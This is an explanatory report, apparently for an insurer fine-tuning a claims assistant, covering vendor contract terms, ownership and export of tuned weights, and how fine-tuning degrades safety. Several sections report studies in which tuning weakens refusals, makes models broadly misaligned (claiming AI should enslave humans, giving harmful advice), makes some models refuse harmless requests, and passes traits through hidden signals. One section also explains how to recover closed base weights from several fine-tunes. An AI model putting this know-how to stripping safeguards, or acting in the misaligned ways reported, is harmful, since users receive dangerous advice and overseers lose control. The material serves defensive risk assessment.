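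An acquisition raises all the same problems at once. If another company buys the vendor's shares, the vendor remains the same legal entity and its contracts normally continue. But the buyer becomes an affiliate, and both OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab allow affiliates to see confidential information if they need it for purposes consistent with the agreement. That is reasonable for a parent company that runs the data centres. It is riskier when the parent trains its own models, and at OkCupid an investment alone was enough for the photos to be shared. If the buyer takes over only the vendor's assets, the insurer's files and adapter may be among them, and what happens next depends on whether the vendor may transfer the contract without the insurer's consent.

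### Clauses that close the gaps

The insurer should ask for the following terms in the signed contract:

- The vendor will not use the training files, prompts, outputs, checkpoints or tuned model to train or improve any model except the insurer's own. "Any model" includes research models and abuse detectors. OpenAI's wording for government buyers is a good starting point.
- No other customer, affiliate or model provider may use the tuned model or its adapter.
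- The vendor may use usage records only to run, secure and bill the service. Anything it calculates from the letters, including loss figures, counts as the insurer's content.
- Staff may read content only when a specific alert or support request requires it. The vendor will say where those staff work and tell the insurer afterwards, unless the law forbids it.
- Permission to share data requires a signature from a named person at the insurer. Changing a setting in the vendor's dashboard doesn't count.
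- The signed contract prevails over web terms, and no later change applies to data the vendor already holds.
- The ban on reuse lasts as long as the vendor or any successor holds the data or anything trained on it. Before a sale, the vendor gives the insurer enough notice to delete its files and leave without a penalty.
- Each year an independent auditor tests the controls that keep customers' files out of the vendor's own training runs. If there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, the auditor may also inspect the records of what went into a particular model.
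- If the vendor breaks the ban, the liability limit doesn't apply, and it must withdraw any model trained on the data until it has retrained the model without it. A large vendor will probably refuse this to a customer with 20,000 letters. In that case the insurer should at least insist on prompt notice of a breach and a higher liability limit, and take the names and diagnoses out of the letters before sending them.

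## Who owns the tuned weights and whether they can be exported

Most vendors' terms give the insurer less than full ownership of its claims assistant, even though the insurer supplied the letters and paid for the training. Its managers may assume they own the model as they would a report they had commissioned, but a vendor can refuse to give them a copy and still keep every promise about reuse.

### Ownership, exclusive use, possession and portability

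Ownership is the legal right to decide who may use, copy or sell the tuned weights. In many countries it is unclear whether copyright protects numbers that a machine calculated, so the contract matters more than the general law. Exclusive use means the vendor promises that nobody else will use the tuned model. A customer has possession if it holds a copy of the weights on machines it controls, and portability if it can run the model outside the vendor's service.

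A customer can own tuned weights and have exclusive use of them without having a copy or being able to run them elsewhere. The insurer's contract might give it ownership of the adapter and bar other companies from using it, while the only copy stays on the vendor's machines. If the vendor then closed the account, the insurer couldn't use the model it owned. Even with a copy, the insurer couldn't run an adapter for a closed model outside the vendor's service. Useful export therefore requires both a copy of the weights and the ability to run them elsewhere.

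### What vendors let customers take away

Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, an undated page for the older Foundry portal, covers tuned models in "serverless" deployments, which run on machines that Microsoft manages. Microsoft promises that a tuned model is available only to the customer, who can delete it at any time, but says the customer can't download it. The page makes no exception for open-weight base models. An insurer that tuned one on its own letters could get the base model from its maker, but couldn't export the tuned weights.

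Amazon's marketing promises customers more than its service terms do. AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, an undated page, tells customers that "Every model you build stays yours" and that custom models stay in their own AWS accounts. AWS's service terms, updated on 11 May 2026, promise "exclusive use" of models customised on Bedrock. A separate clause promises the same for Nova models customised on SageMaker, AWS's platform for training and running models, or through Nova Forge, which lets customers start from unfinished versions of Nova. Neither clause mentions ownership. Another clause forbids customers to extract model weights from listed services, including Bedrock and Nova Forge.

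AWS's technical guides also conflict with its marketing on where tuned Nova models are kept. *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* describes the storage bucket for the results as "Amazon-owned". Customers have to contact AWS support to empty that kind of bucket, according to the *Amazon Nova customization FAQs*. If a claimant asked for erasure, the insurer would therefore have to ask AWS to delete a model that AWS's marketing calls the insurer's own.

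Customers can move these models within AWS. They can import a tuned Nova model into Bedrock, as AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* explains. Since February 2026 they have also been able to run one on SageMaker and choose the type of processor, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models*. Bedrock customers can copy custom models to other AWS regions and share them with other AWS accounts in the same organisation. But none of AWS's guides to customising, importing and deploying Nova models describes a way to download the weights. A company that pays Nova Forge's entry price, which Info-Tech Research Group puts at $100,000, should assume that it will get sole use of a model without a copy of the weights.

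The import into Bedrock worked only in Virginia, and SageMaker's new option was first offered in Virginia and Oregon. A European insurer that used either would have had to run its claims assistant in the United States.

The insurer is more likely to be able to export its tuned weights if it uses an open-weight model on SageMaker. AWS says customers can train there with data in their own buckets, and the May 2026 ban on extracting weights doesn't list SageMaker as a whole. But AWS's marketing page doesn't mention export, so before starting the job, the insurer should ask where the finished weights will be stored.

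Google lets customers export open-weight models that they tune on its platform. According to an August 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Tune an open model*, the finished files go to a folder in the customer's own storage, and the customer can deploy the model elsewhere. Customers can choose between an adapter and full fine-tuning.

A tuned Gemini model, by contrast, appears in a list in Google Cloud's console. Unit 42 had to exploit a security flaw to copy tuned adapters out of Google's platform in 2024, because Google had disabled the console's export button for them. That is fairly good evidence that Google didn't intend customers to export such adapters. Google could have enabled the button since then, but a Gemini adapter would still need Gemini to run.

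Tinker's terms, last updated on 10 January 2026, are the most detailed. Thinking Machines Lab says it may let customers download "Available Weights", meaning open models that it designates, together with the customer's changes to them. The definition covers only models that existed on that date so, read literally, the terms give a customer who tunes a newer open model no contractual right to the result.

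The company excludes its own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing. It keeps ownership of the base model but doesn't claim ownership of a customer's changes. A customer could therefore have a good claim to own an adapter that the company has no duty to hand over. The company released the weights of its Inkling model six months after it wrote these terms, so a customer who wants to export a tuned Inkling should get written permission.

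When an agreement ends, Thinking Machines Lab promises to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep the customer's content and Available Weights ready for download for 30 days. It makes no such promise if it ends the agreement because the customer broke the terms. This exception is a risk for the insurer because the acceptable use policy forbids customers to upload health information. Unless a signed enterprise agreement allowed it to upload the medical letters, the insurer would break the terms with its first batch and could lose the 30-day download period.

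| Service | Exclusive use promised | Ownership | Can the customer take a copy? | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, serverless | Yes | – | No | Undated |
| AWS, Bedrock | Yes | – | Terms forbid extracting weights | May 2026 |
| AWS, Nova on SageMaker or Nova Forge | Yes | "Yours" in marketing, not mentioned in the exclusive-use clause | No method described | May 2026; marketing undated |
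| Google, Gemini | – | – | Export button disabled in 2024 | – |
| Google, open models | – | – | Yes | August 2025 |
| Tinker, designated open models | – | Base belongs to its maker | Yes | January 2026 |
| Tinker, the vendor's own models | – | Vendor owns the base and doesn't claim the customer's changes | Only if the vendor agrees in writing | January 2026 |

A dash means that the vendor says nothing on the point in the document concerned.

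### What an export contains

The insurer should specify which kind of file it wants, because "the model" could mean an adapter, the full merged weights, or a checkpoint from which training can resume.

An adapter file contains the matrices B and A for each part of the model that training changed. A small settings file lists the rank, the scaling factor and the names of the matrices to change. The adapter for the 7-billion-weight model described earlier is about 0.11 GB. To use it, the insurer loads the base model and then attaches the adapter.

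The adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Suppose one weight in that model is 0.50 and the adapter adds 0.03. In another model, the weight in the same position might be −0.20 and have a different function, so adding 0.03 to it would have nothing to do with writing claims letters. If the two models' matrices differ in size, the software will reject the adapter. If they are the same size, as they may be in two releases of one model, the adapter can load without an error but produce worse answers.

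An insurer that exports an adapter should therefore also save the exact release of the base model, its tokeniser and its prompt format, since the model's maker can take old releases offline.

To make merged weights, software calculates W + BA for every matrix the adapter changes and saves the results as a complete model. In the same example, the merged model takes up about 14 GB and needs no separate adapter. Merging can introduce small rounding errors, so the insurer should test the merged model before using it.

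A checkpoint with optimiser state also contains the two running averages for each trained weight. Software commonly stores these as 32-bit numbers, which adds about 0.44 GB to the adapter and would add 56 GB with full fine-tuning of the same model. The insurer can usually leave this state out because it would retrain from the base model if the letters changed.

### Why a vendor won't release merged weights for a closed model

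Merged weights contain nearly everything the model provider is trying to keep private. If the insurer had both the merged matrix W' and its adapter, it could recover the original by subtraction:

W = W' − BA

Even without a separate copy of the adapter, the merged model could probably do most of what the base model can. If the vendor allowed customers to export merged weights, a competitor could order one cheap tuning job and obtain a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

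Withholding the adapter wouldn't keep the original weights secret for long, because a customer could order several fine-tuning jobs and compare the results. Each merged matrix is the same original matrix W plus a different low-rank change. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed in 2024 that several LoRA-tuned versions are enough to recover the original weights of image and language models very closely, without the training data or the adapters.

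Their method starts with a guess at W, such as the average of the tuned versions. It subtracts the guess from each version and estimates that version's adapter as the low-rank matrix closest to what is left. It then removes the estimated adapters and averages the results to improve the guess. After many repetitions, the guess settles close to the original. Two versions leave too many possible answers, because the difference between them can be divided into two low-rank changes in many ways. Each further version rules out some of these.

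An adapter alone reveals far less than the full tuned weights, but its dimensions show how wide the base model's layers are and how many of them training changed. Some companies keep these details secret, so the provider of a closed model has a modest reason to withhold the adapter. The customer couldn't run it without the base model anyway.

The need to protect a secret base model can't justify withholding an adapter for an open-weight model. Anyone can already download the base, and the tuned version differs from it only because of the customer's data. Microsoft may have other reasons for banning downloads, such as simpler support or income from hosting.

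### Whether EU law gives the customer a right to the weights

The EU's Data Act, adopted in December 2023, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers and take their data with them. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. *Data Act*, a notice from the cloud company Akamai, gives the same date for new contract terms on switching. AWS's service terms include an addendum for customers covered by the Act.

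Under the Act, a vendor can require no more than two months' notice of a switch. It then normally has up to 30 days to complete it, and the customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. The *Data Act Addendum* of Aiven, a company that runs databases for others, adopts the two-month notice period for customers moving to the same type of service elsewhere. From 12 January 2027, vendors can no longer charge for switching.

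The right covers "exportable data", which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes as data generated by the customer's use of the service. The Act defines the term more narrowly as input and output data, including metadata, but excluding anything protected by the vendor's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. The training letters, the prompts and the assistant's drafts fit this definition easily. Tuned weights are harder to place because the definition doesn't mention them.

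The insurer could argue that a tuning job takes letters as input and produces weights as output. The vendor could reply that weights are part of the machinery that processes data, not data the customer stored or generated. The insurer's argument seems reasonable, but the exclusion for trade secrets could still apply.

The insurer probably couldn't obtain the merged weights of a closed model, because they contain the provider's secret. The exclusion also protects third parties, so Microsoft could rely on it for a model that belongs to OpenAI. The insurer has a slightly stronger claim to an adapter alone, but the adapter would be useless if no other vendor could run the base model.

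The insurer's case is strongest when a vendor tunes an open-weight model and refuses to release the adapter. The base model is public, other companies can host it, and the adapter seems unlikely to reveal any secret. The Act also covers "digital assets", which are things the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the vendor. If the open model's licence gives everyone the right to modify it, the insurer could argue that its adapter is such an asset.

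Vendors may try to use their own contract definitions to limit what customers can export. For example, Megaport's *Data Act Addendum (EU Data Act)* excludes the company's "proprietary platform information, infrastructure data and trade secrets" from the data that customers can move. A fine-tuning vendor could put adapters in a similar category. However, the Act requires vendors to list in the contract what they exempt because of trade secrets, and it doesn't let them use those exemptions to obstruct or delay a switch. The insurer should check whether that list includes tuned weights before it signs. If it doesn't, the insurer should ask the vendor to name them as exportable.

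In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter switching rules for services that a vendor has adapted to one customer's needs. The proposal would cover only contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025, so it wouldn't apply to one the insurer signed now. The insurer's lawyers should check the text currently in force, because the final wording could differ.

### What the customer gains and loses by holding a copy

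An exported model gives the customer some protection if the vendor raises prices, stops offering a service or suspends the account. Under Thinking Machines Lab's January 2026 terms, price changes take effect as soon as the company publishes them. The company can also suspend a customer immediately, for example if it reasonably decides that the customer's use could expose it to legal liability, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Customers have 30 days to download their content when the agreement ends, but the terms don't promise this during a suspension. The insurer should therefore download its weights as soon as training finishes.

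AWS gives more warning. In its customer agreement, AWS promises, with some exceptions, at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function that a customer is using. That gives the customer time to train a replacement, but it doesn't help a customer whose account AWS has suspended.

A copy is useful only if the insurer can run it. A model with 7 billion weights fits on a single suitable processor. Amazon's open-weight Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which would take up 2,200 GB in 16-bit format and need a group of expensive machines. For a model of that size, the insurer would need another vendor that hosts the same base model and accepts customers' adapters, and it should find one in advance.

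However, exporting the adapter would give the insurer another sensitive file to guard. At 0.11 GB, it fits on a memory stick, and it may have memorised policyholders' details. A thief could query it as many times as needed and see the probability of every token, with no vendor to notice or stop the attempts. The insurer would also have to check every copy when a claimant asks for erasure.

The insurer would also lose whatever protection the vendor provides around the model. For instance, AWS runs automated abuse detection on Nova Forge models deployed through SageMaker, according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. The insurer would have to supply filters, access controls and logs itself if it ran the model on its own machines.

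Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that leaked weights are hard to deal with because there is no reliable way to stop people using or sharing existing copies. They note that when an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could return to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

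Casper and colleagues write about models that anyone can download. A private adapter in an encrypted archive is much less dangerous, and the insurer can still stop its own staff from using it. But if the adapter leaks, the insurer would be in the same position as the maker of an open model, with personal data also at stake.

For an open-weight model, keeping one encrypted copy of the tuned weights offline seems worth the risk if the claims department depends on the assistant. If the assistant is a pilot that claims handlers could do without for a month, the insurer would probably be safer without the copy.

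### Keeping the means to rebuild the model

Instead of exporting the weights, the insurer can keep what it needs to tune another model: the training file, the instruction given to the assistant, the training settings, the held-back letters and the scores that a new version has to reach. For reinforcement fine-tuning, it also needs the grader. With a closed base model, this is usually the only protection available.

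The approach suits the insurer because training on a few thousand letters takes hours, and the expensive part of the project was choosing and cleaning the letters. The insurer could also move to a newer base model, whereas an exported adapter would tie it to an old one. However, even if the new assistant handled ordinary claims equally well, it might make different mistakes on unusual ones, so the insurer would have to repeat all its tests. If the vendor had cut it off without notice, the insurer would also have no assistant in the meantime.

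Some training methods make rebuilding harder. Nova Forge lets customers mix their own data with training data selected by Amazon, which helps the model keep its general abilities, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*. A customer who relied on that mixture may not be able to recreate it at another vendor. Leaving settings on automatic causes a smaller version of the same problem, so the insurer should record the values the vendor used.

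The insurer should also keep the replies its handlers wrote themselves, because training its next assistant on the current one's drafts might breach AWS's terms. The May 2026 terms generally forbid customers to use AWS's AI services to generate content expressly for training another model. Drafts written for real claims may fall outside that ban, since nobody generated them for training.

Unlike exported weights, a training file contains the letters in plain text, so keeping it can be the greater privacy risk. The GDPR doesn't allow a company to keep personal data indefinitely in case it might be useful. The insurer should keep a version with names replaced and unnecessary medical details removed, and delete the rest on a fixed schedule.

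The insurer can best check whether the saved material is complete by using it to tune a second base model while the first assistant is still running. It could do this with another vendor, if its privacy terms allow, and compare the two models on the held-back letters. If a setting were missing or a file unusable, the insurer would lose a day's work, but the claims department would still have its assistant.

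## How fine-tuning changes a model's safety behaviour

Scores on held-back letters measure how well a new assistant handles claims, but not whether it still refuses harmful requests. Model providers usually train their models to refuse such requests, for example when a user asks for malware. Fine-tuning changes the weights that this training shaped or, with an adapter, adds to them. Fine-tuning on the insurer's letters rewards the model only for predicting the handlers' replies, so the model can reach a very low loss while losing some of its safety training.

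### Three different problems

Harmful training data is the most obvious cause of unsafe behaviour after fine-tuning. If the examples show an assistant helping with requests it should refuse, the model learns to help with them too, and often with other harmful requests that aren't in the examples.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. The insurer's letters would pass any screening for dangerous content, but if the handlers answered all of them, the model trains on 20,000 examples of answering and none of refusing.

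Fine-tuning a model on narrow data can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions, such as by deceiving users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, if some handlers' replies quietly misstated claimants' right to appeal, a model tuned on them might start giving harmful advice about health or money in response to innocent questions.

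A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse openly harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave such models a standard test made up of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of the problem. An insurer that tested only for refusals could miss the misalignment.

### How much tuning weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on just ten harmful examples. Both models then answered most harmful prompts, including some on subjects the examples hadn't covered. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo this way cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, according to the researchers' Stanford HAI summary, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened the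 models' safeguards, though less.

Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, including ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with 1 for a fully compliant, specific and convincing answer. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. In a smaller trial, a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93.

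These are worst cases, because for each model and method the researchers tried 40 training configurations and reported the most harmful result that preserved the model's abilities. The runs on harmless data, which are closer to the insurer's situation, averaged 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.85 for deliberate attacks. Even the 0.35 is an average of worst results, so a typical tuning job should do less damage.

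Some companies also tune a guard model, a separate model that screens messages for harmful content. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tuned three guard models for three epochs on 2,000 everyday instructions and answers. For one of them, WildGuard, the average success rate of harmful prompts across four benchmarks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The rate rose on every benchmark, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

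The researchers also tested all three guards on only 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian refused 17 before tuning and none afterwards, when all its answers were incoherent or off topic. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one to three, but this result may be unreliable because the researchers searched for words of refusal, and guard models normally return a label such as "unsafe". A company would also be more likely to tune a guard on labelled examples than on general instructions. The study is good evidence that harmless data can break a guard model, but it doesn't show much about how often this happens in practice.

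In *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026), Han and Takahashi took models that other people had tuned and published, and compared each one with the official chat version of its base model on 15 benchmarks. The table shows the average change in percentage points, where a positive number means the tuned models did worse.

| Base model | Models compared | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
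|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

In two of the four groups, the tuned models were slightly better on average at refusing harmful requests. The most consistent loss was in general ability. The small Qwen models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, which would be a serious fault in a claims assistant that has to discuss overdoses and assaults.

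Individual models differ widely from the averages. One of the small Qwen models improved by 18.5 points at refusing harmful requests, while another got 13.5 points worse. The Llama-3.2-1B group also includes Meta's original model from before it was trained to follow instructions, which isn't a fine-tune of the chat version. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 to 3.1 points for harmful requests and from 4.8 to 0.6 points for cyberattacks.

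Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models rather than a random sample, and included some whose refusals had been weakened on purpose by their makers. The insurer therefore can't use the table to predict how much safety its own model will lose. The table does suggest that tuning often leaves most of a model's refusals intact.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that each contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave users harmful or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers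 to the same questions. GPT-4.1, tuned the same way, gave them about 50% of the time.

The researchers then changed the training data to find the cause. Models tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models tuned on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers suspect the cause is the intent the examples imply, since hiding a flaw from a customer is deceptive but supplying a flawed example for a lesson is not. Models tuned to comply with harmful requests also did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests.

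Other datasets also produce the effect, and some are closer to an insurer's work. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has a similar effect.

Most of these datasets are at least partly synthetic, with bad answers that a model was prompted to write. Betley and colleagues describe one test that used incorrect answers written by people. This also caused broad misalignment, but the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers tended to be incoherent as well. It is still unclear whether the ordinary mistakes in an insurer's old letters could have the same effect.

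If a model wrote the training examples, reading them may not be enough to rule out the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers, then removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. They found that training on the rest could still pass on the misalignment. If the insurer trains a new assistant on an old one's drafts, the new one might inherit faults that no one could see by reading them.

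### How well the finding holds up

The largest replication, Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), found the effect in far fewer models. They confirmed it in GPT-4o, then tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code. They compared each with the same model tuned on secure code, to separate the influence of the flaws from that of tuning in general. They ran each test twice with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three other models did in one.

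Both of those models have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible. But other researchers, cited by Betley and colleagues, found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights after training them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. Insecure code may be a weak trigger for small models.

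The headline figure of 20% also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original researchers chose their eight main questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Rates also depend on the scoring, which another AI model does in most of these studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that changing the judge or the cut-off shifts the rates substantially, even when the answers are the same.

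Even the length of the training answers can affect whether fine-tuning misaligns a model. Rao and colleagues tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

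Measurements of refusals are unstable too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. The three judge models Han and Takahashi used all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. A gap of a few points between two versions of the claims assistant on a safety test may therefore not reflect a real difference in safety.

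### Why training on one task affects safety

A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. A "direction" is a particular pattern of change across that list. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) explains that researchers have found a single direction that influences whether a model refuses. There is similar evidence for emergent misalignment. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that strengthening one direction in a normal chat model produced up to 50% misaligned answers, and that suppressing it removed the misalignment.

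If safety depends on so few directions, training for another task could easily overwrite them. This may have happened to Granite Guardian. The researchers identified the 32 directions that best captured the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and 77% of the change in the model's activations fell within them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights themselves during training. They first worked out a "danger direction", V, which points from the original weights towards those of a harmful version of the model. Let θ₀ be the weights before tuning and θₜ the weights after t steps. The distance the model has moved in the dangerous direction is then

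p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩

where V has length 1 and the brackets stand for the inner product: multiply each weight's change by the matching number in V, then add up the results. When the researchers tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, p rose quickly from 0 to 6, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1. The model seems to have tolerated a certain amount of drift and then failed quite suddenly. A good safety result from an early checkpoint is therefore no guarantee for a later one.

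Some harmless examples push the model's weights further in the dangerous direction than others. Wang and colleagues use this difference to give each example a risk score, which could help a customer or vendor remove the riskiest examples before training.

The reason narrow data has such broad effects is less clear. One explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. "Give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about investments but good advice about everything else".

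There is also evidence that safety isn't neatly separate from a model's other abilities. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Ponkshe and colleagues titled *Safety subspaces are not distinct*. Shared components don't prove a shared function, because a model may use many of the same components for unrelated tasks.

The measurements don't always match behaviour. Han and Takahashi found that the shift in a model's refusal direction was a poor guide to how much worse the model had become. The direction hardly moved in Sushi-Coder, a Qwen model, yet the model's average score across safety and ability fell by almost 14 points. After tuning, WildGuard let more harmful prompts through, even though one measure of how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts improved slightly. Concentrated safety directions probably explain part of the damage, but a vendor can't rely on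 measuring them to tell whether a tuned model is safe.

### Countermeasures and their costs

#### Adding safe examples

The simplest countermeasure is to mix good examples into the training data. This requires extra training time and collecting the examples, but the bigger risk is hiding the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples, the rate was 22.3%.

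Adding the good examples afterwards worked better. The researchers tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, and it then gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time in the code format and almost never otherwise. To do the same, the insurer would need one and a half times as many examples as it has letters. It would also have to test the result with questions that look like claims letters, where any remaining problem is most likely to show.

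Another method, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so the model is less likely to behave that way elsewhere. It needs no extra examples, but Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions similar to the one used in training could bring the misalignment back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which the method made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

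#### Training less

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of its task. By stopping earlier, they avoided measurable misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful because, in their experiments with a different model, performance on the task kept improving after misalignment began to appear, so stopping early would have lost some of that improvement. Stopping early may also only hide the problem, since under adversarial prompts the version of Qwen3-235B whose training was stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one.

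Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft might not be able to stop fine-tuning early enough to keep a model safe. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps, and the last safe one came before the end of the first epoch. The two companies' services don't save a checkpoint until that epoch ends.

Lowering the learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller, is easier. With GPT-4o, reducing the rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But this was a single setting on one model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong runs that were better aligned and had learned the training data equally well.

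#### Protecting the safety directions

Training can also penalise changes to the parts of the model that seem to matter for safety. The guard-model researchers did this by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The safety loss grows as the model's activations move away from their original values along the safety directions. The weight of this loss, λ, rises when the task and safety objectives conflict. With this method, the success rate of harmful prompts against WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower than before tuning, and Granite Guardian's refusals recovered to 15 out of 20.

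The original model has to run alongside the new one during part of the training, which takes more computing power. Protection also depends on which harmful prompts the researchers use to find the directions. WildGuard got worse on prompts about physical harm, which was poorly represented among those prompts. The researchers didn't list performance on the new task among their measurements, so it is unclear how much the penalty reduced learning of that task.

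Some model providers might prefer to make the base model resistant to losing its safety behaviour before customers tune it. So far, attempts to do this have mostly failed and have reduced the model's general ability. In the TamperBench tests, the published version of one such defence, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the general ability test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

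#### Repairing the model afterwards

Han and Takahashi's method adds a very small adapter that strengthens the safety direction of the original chat model. The method needs no further training, and the same adapter can be used on many models built on the same base model. They compared it with two earlier methods on the eight Llama-3.2-1B models. The table shows the average improvement in percentage points.

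| Method | Refusing harmful requests | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | 5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | 5.9 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

The new adapter looks good on these small models, but they scored so low on general ability to begin with that the test could hardly detect a loss. On the larger Qwen3.5-27B models, the adapter improved refusals of harmful requests by 5.6 points, but it reduced acceptance of harmless ones by 7.6 points and general ability by 2.5 points. Three of the eight Llama models got worse overall.

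Adjusting a model's activations while it answers has only partly repaired emergent misalignment. For the Llama model tuned on risky financial advice, two versions of this method reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, which is still far too high for a claims department.

The insurer's access to the model determines which of these methods it can use. On a managed service with a closed model, it can usually choose the training examples and often the learning rate, but it can't change the loss or attach a repair adapter unless the vendor offers this. With an open-weight model that it can export, it could try all of these methods, but it would need people who know how to train models.

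## What vendors check before a tuned model can be used

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm, so Microsoft and OpenAI check each job twice. They screen the training file for harmful content before training starts, and they test the finished model before the customer can use it. Failing either check could stop the insurer's project.

### Microsoft's procedure

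Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an undated guide that covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, gives the fullest description of a vendor's checks. Before training, Microsoft's software scans the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job.

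This scan looks for harmful content, not personal data, so a letter containing a policyholder's full medical history can pass, while one that describes a beating may not.

After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often its answers contain the same four kinds of content. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. As before, Microsoft names the categories, tells the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job, and doesn't charge. In its general safety evaluation tool, Microsoft uses one GPT-4o model to write hostile prompts and another to rate the risk in each answer from very low to high. The fine-tuning test uses Azure's built-in safety metrics, so it probably works much the same way.

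Microsoft sets the thresholds. Customers can't change them, and any content filters they have configured for their live models don't affect the thresholds. The guide doesn't give the severity level or the acceptable rate.

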